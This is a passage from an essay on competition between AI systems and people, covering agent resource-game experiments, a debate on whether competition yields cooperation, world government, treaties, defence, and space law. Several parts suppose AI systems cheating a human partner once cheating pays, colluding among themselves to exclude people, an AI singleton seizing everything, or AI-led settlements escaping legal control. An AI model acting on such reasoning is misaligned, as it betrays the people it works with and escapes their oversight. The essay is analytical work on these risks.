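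When the resource had room for more than about half of the agents, varied agents that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When there was less room, agents that tried to use it at random did better. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, whereas seven agents that each try with a probability of one in seven would overload it in only 26 per cent.

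The comparison favours the random agents somewhat, because Johnson set their probability from the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not know. He also reports that some agents in the sophisticated population won 84.2 per cent of the time while the system was failing. But an agent wins by holding back during an overload, so a high score doesn't mean it got more of the resource.

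The most sophisticated agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three and one loner. When the resource was scarce, these groups reduced overloads compared with learning alone, because at most three agents tended to move together. But Johnson's program supplied the rules for joining and leaving groups, so the experiment can't show that AI agents would form them unprompted. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 language-model agents did form groups by talking to each other. Attendance at their simulated bar then settled slightly above its capacity.

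Johnson and Dhwanil Mori, his co-author on the bar paper, also tried GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the resource game and found that more capable models did worse. Much stronger models have come out since. These experiments suggest that competing AI systems can waste a scarce resource, which would be bad for people who need it too. They don't test which lineages selection would favour, because none of the agents could reproduce.

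### Can competition produce kindness?

In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Beren Millidge argues that hard competition among many AI systems could produce cooperation and values that people would recognise. He is answering the fear that such competition removes every value except a drive to gain resources and reproduce. He points out that human kindness and friendship evolved under intense competition, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. Anger and envy also supported cooperation by making people punish cheats.

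Competitors can remain different from one another. Many kinds of plankton survive in a fairly uniform ocean, even though they compete for the same sunlight. When one kind becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

Cooperation of this sort requires that the parties have roughly equal power, gain from working together, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Millidge thinks AI systems could meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they might exchange thoughts directly and inspect each other for signs of deceit. But he also thinks people follow general rules such as "don't steal" because they can't work out the best moment to cheat in every case. He sees a possible problem in that AI systems might be clever enough to do so, and would then cooperate by constant calculation, without values in the usual sense.

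Commenters on the transcript replied that AI systems could cooperate with each other and leave people out. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but one commenter thought a world of only companies would be dead. Another pointed to how people have treated less powerful animals.

A further objection is that an AI system that cooperates only for gain will stop when it no longer gains by cooperating. Suppose a system earns 3 units a year by working with a person. If it cheats her, it earns 5 units in the first year and 1 a year afterwards without her. Over ten years, it earns 30 units by cooperating and 14 by cheating. If it later learns to earn 3 units a year alone, it can earn 32 over ten years by cheating. A system that wanted only the income would then leave, while one that valued the person for her own sake would stay. Lo and Zhao's lineages likewise stop helping when it no longer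 improves their growth.

A reply that appears to be Millidge's accepts that competition doesn't always produce good values and that AI cooperation need not include people. That leaves the disagreement mostly about whether people would have enough power to be worth including. Millidge suggests building as many well-meaning AI systems as possible, so they can band together against the others. He also hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people join in the AI systems' faster exchanges, but keeping up with those exchanges wouldn't necessarily give people anything to contribute to them.

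## Three ways the competition could be stopped

Taxes like those Moravec wanted for robot companies work only if the companies can't leave. People can reward helpful AI lineages only while they have something those lineages need. A lasting restraint would have to bind everyone who could gain by ignoring it, or protect those who accept it from those who don't. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers three arrangements that might do this: a world government, strong agreement among many powers, and a strong defensive advantage.

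They would be meant to avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as it arguably did with farming. Such a future could still turn out well. The term excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

### A world government

A world government in Assadi's sense has a monopoly on legitimate force wherever people or their successors live, including in space. It could forbid whatever gives the more efficient population its advantage, such as machines that establish settlements without people, and no rival state would exist to benefit from allowing them.

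States might gradually hand over power to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can refuse to help a country with nuclear power but can't send troops. Or one country might conquer the others. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. The last figure is somewhat high, because the ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's rose about 17-fold, and the same increase would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75. Even 95 per cent might not be enough to conquer an opponent with nuclear weapons.

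AI could help such a government last. Human rulers die and their successors want different things, but an AI system that enforces a constitution need not age, and its operators could restore an earlier copy if its goals drifted. But the government would have to form before settlements spread beyond its reach.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that, under certain conditions, only a single highest-level decision-maker, which he calls a singleton, could permanently control evolution. He worried that beings devoted entirely to work and reproduction would gradually replace those that also spend time and resources on what makes life worth living. A group that restrains only its own members leaves more room for everyone else. Inspectors could try to stop such beings from arising, but the effort might fail if even one escaped and multiplied. If inspection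 had a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance of a thousand years without a failure would be 37 per cent. So someone has to change the incentives everywhere at once, for example by taxing pure expansion until it brings no advantage.

According to Bostrom's later essay *What is a Singleton?*, all singletons share only the ability to solve global coordination problems, and they may be good, bad or neutral. A singleton could be a government, but an AI system that nobody could resist would also qualify, and it could end the competition by taking everything itself. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes Bostrom's view that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

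The obvious danger is tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2008), gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He had explained on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it, but has to expose them to outside ideas to keep up with freer countries. A world regime would not have this problem. It could also forbid all change without falling behind anyone, which would stop machine populations from growing. A totalitarian world government might therefore be one of the most reliable ways to stop the competition.

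The Cato Institute points out that people harmed by a world government could not move to another country. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that bodies set up to monitor dangerous technology would concentrate power that a tyrant could capture.

Robin Hanson fears that a world government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), he observes that large software systems and legal codes become harder to change with age, that older firms grow more slowly, and that industries with very few firms innovate less. He leaves open whether global governance is more like these or more like a biosphere, which keeps producing new forms. If it does decay, the settlements it was holding back could resume their expansion.

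Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a highly capable government that aims to preserve itself and please its residents. Such a government might block every rival, sparing people competition from machines, while the population lived comfortably but shrank towards extinction.

### Agreement among many powers

Competing powers may be able to restrain themselves without a common ruler. Assadi gives the example of the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which had too many boats for its waters in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day every boat moved one spot along, so everybody got a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. On a much larger scale, countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and restricted trade in them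 with countries that stayed outside the agreement.

An agreement to limit expansion would be harder to reach, partly because each side has reasons to hide its strength. For example, two settlements might dispute 100 plots of land, both knowing that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for all of them and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 plots in the fighting. The first can expect 50 plots' worth from a war and the second 30, so both prefer any deal that gives the first between 50 and 70. But if the first secretly has twice as many factories as the second believes, it may hold out for 90. It could prove its strength by revealing the factories, but this would also show the second where to attack.

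Assadi suggests that cryptography might help here. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. If anyone ever builds reliable lie detectors, leaders could use them to prove that they mean what they say.

Keeping the agreement is a separate problem. A machine settlement that starts with a tenth of the resources and doubles its holdings every year will have 78 per cent of the total after five years if its human neighbour's holdings don't grow. It will then be strong enough to demand new terms, whatever it promises today. The neighbour can foresee this and may decide to fight while it still has the advantage. Unequal growth can therefore cause a war even if neither side wants one.

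Each side could deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it cheats. This works only if the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating, which is unlikely if the gain is a solar system and the cheats will never return to use the money. Another proposal is for rivals to jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement whatever their makers later want.

The makers would have to trust each other's code. In 2015, entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards programs that look harmless but aren't, had to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament by confirming that an object was a real warhead without revealing its design. The winning program behaved correctly in tests, but in a real inspection it could pass an object containing very little nuclear material. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

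Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to avoid such tricks by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because systems like today's may understand their own inner workings about as little as we understand our brains.

Agreement would also be easier if the parties wanted less. People tend to value each extra dollar less as they get richer, which makes fighting for more money less attractive. But a machine population might value its millionth star as much as its first.

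### When defence is cheap

If holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, a less efficient society can keep its territory without anyone's agreement. Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whose foragers were safe from farmers as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

The Andaman Islands also show how such protection can end. After Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858, disease and violence reduced one group, the Great Andamanese, from several thousand people to a few dozen. The people of nearby North Sentinel Island still live as foragers, largely because India forbids outsiders to approach. The sea used to protect them, but now they depend on the law of a far more powerful society.

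Future weapons might favour defenders again, and distance may protect settlements around other stars. The expansion of the universe will eventually protect groups of galaxies from each other, but a society has to survive until then, which may require giving up a great deal of consumption.

Being easy to defend protects a settlement from invasion, but not from competition inside its borders. A human settlement that no one could invade might still let its own machines buy up the farmland, and would then face all the property questions that arise in Korinek's economy.

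Strong defences can also make the other two safeguards harder to achieve, because those defences protect countries that refuse to join a world government and settlements that break a treaty.

### The chance that all three are missing

Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

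He gives no figures, but if each safeguard had, for example, a 60 per cent chance of being absent given that the earlier ones were absent, the chance that all three were absent would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent.

| Chance that each safeguard is absent, given that the earlier ones are | Chance that all three are absent |
|---|---|
| 90% | 73% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.8% |

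To get the result below 1 per cent, someone would have to be about 80 per cent sure of each safeguard in turn, or almost certain of one. Assadi thinks few people have good grounds for such confidence. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI before any of this matters, the 22 per cent falls to about 19 per cent.

The words "given that" matter because the same conditions may determine whether each of the three safeguards is absent. Suppose there is an even chance that reliable monitoring is possible. If it is, each safeguard independently has a 20 per cent chance of being absent, and if it is not, all three are certain to be absent. Each safeguard then has a 60 per cent chance of being absent overall, but the chance that all three are absent together is about 50 per cent. Multiplying the three averages would give 22 per cent, less than half the correct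 figure.

The bound also assumes that competition decides the outcome whenever nothing restrains it, which is doubtful. Assadi himself mentions practices that persist although they seem to hold countries back. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer. He suspects that they can do this because they are rich, and because technology changes too quickly for selection to take effect. A practice that lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points a year takes about 700 years to halve a country's relative size. If growth and invention eventually stop, selection will have enough time to eliminate such practices.

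Tomasik reports an argument by Paul Christiano, related to the strategy-stealing assumption, that competition favours patience over selfishness. Tomasik accepts that some patient altruists may stay competitive, but expects them to remain a minority. Selfish people who expected to live for a billion years would be equally patient, and he doesn't see how planning a million years ahead would help anyone defeat a corporation that plans shrewdly for the next few years. Even if competition favours patience, a patient civilisation could keep its values and still replace its people with machines.

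Unrestrained competition also has a limited effect when the two populations need different resources, as in Europe's wetlands, or when settlements don't pass on their habits. So 22 per cent is better read as the chance that nothing restrains the competition. If unrestrained competition had a 50 per cent chance of displacing people, the chance of displacement by this route would be about 11 per cent.

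### Who may own an asteroid

Space law is a test of how well agreements restrain expansion. More than 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It bars them from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means. Each state must also authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers.

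The treaty contains no rule on mining. The Moon Agreement of 1979 prohibits ownership of resources in the ground and commits its members to an international system for extracting them, but fewer than 20 states belong to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

Several countries have settled the question in national law. An American law of 2015 gives US citizens the right to own, use and sell the material they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. These laws don't grant ownership of an asteroid itself, but a company that mined a whole asteroid would own all of the metal.

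The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, support this reading by treating extraction as compatible with the ban on national appropriation. They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, where others should coordinate with the operator before doing anything that might interfere. About 60 states had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not. A United Nations working group is drafting principles on space resources and is due to finish in 2027. As of 2026, no widely accepted international rule limits how much anyone may take or requires them to share it.

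In practice this favours whoever arrives first. A row of factories, each with its own safety zone, could keep everyone else off a crater without anyone claiming to own it. The ban on appropriation may also make it harder to protect people, because a government that reserved half of the Moon for human settlers would in effect be claiming territory.

Governments can enforce these rules as long as a settlement needs something from Earth. They can refuse launch licences, freeze bank accounts, close markets and arrest managers. If a lunar factory that builds copies of itself has to import even 4 per cent of each copy, stopping those shipments stops its growth. Once a settlement is self-sufficient, only force could make it comply.

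A settlement might also have legal excuses. States register the objects they launch, but it is unclear who would be responsible for a factory that machines built on an asteroid from local metal. If human settlers declared independence, they could argue that their new state had never joined the treaty. An AI-led settlement might have no citizens for any government to prosecute. The law would also have to change much faster than it does now. The working group has five years to draft its principles, and a settlement that doubled in size every year would grow 32-fold in that time.

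### What a society pays for acting alone

Narrower measures don't require the whole world to agree, but a society that adopts one alone may fall behind neighbours that don't. Reserving land for people is cheap at first. If an acre rents for $160 a year for crops and $1,000 for solar panels, keeping 100,000 acres as farmland costs $84 million a year in lost rent. If machines later bid $50,000 an acre, the same reserve would cost about $5 billion a year, and the temptation to sell it would grow.

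Reserves also depend on whoever makes the law. In 1887, the US Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided up land that Native American tribes held in common and opened much of it to buyers. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Much of the lost land was sold legally, under a law the tribes had little say in.

A tax on machine-owned wealth costs more because it slows growth. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, a 4 per cent tax cuts growth from 20 per cent a year to about 15. If only one of two equal societies adopted this tax, it would have half as much machine capital as the other after about 16 years, and an eighth as much after 49, even if no owner moved away. A tax on land rent avoids this problem on Earth, but it is difficult to apply in space, where nobody can own the land. A tax on extracted metal would give companies a reason to mine under another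 country's flag.

Limits on copying hold a society back more than any other measure. Suppose two societies start equal, but one lets its machines double every two years and the other only every ten. After 20 years, the first has 1,024 times as many machines as it started with, and the second has four times as many, or 0.4 per cent of the combined total. Such a limit makes sense only if the society has very strong defences or its rivals accept the limit too. Inspectors could count factories more easily than programs, since factories are hard to hide.

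One way to limit the competition without slowing the economy is to make parents provide for their offspring out of their own wealth. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes what happens if every new being instead receives resources from a common pool. Those that reproduce most take more and more of the pool, and the population grows until resources run short. For example, if 50,000 people share $1 billion a year, each gets $20,000. If somebody adds 950,000 copies of an AI system with equal rights, each gets $1,000. Making parents provide for their offspring protects the pool, but it doesn't stop machines from multiplying if they earn enough to pay for their own copies.

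One commenter on the summary sees the same problem with votes. If AI systems can vote and anyone can pay to copy them, rich people can buy elections by paying for more copies. A society could avoid this by giving the vote only to humans, as Moravec proposed, even if its neighbours didn't.
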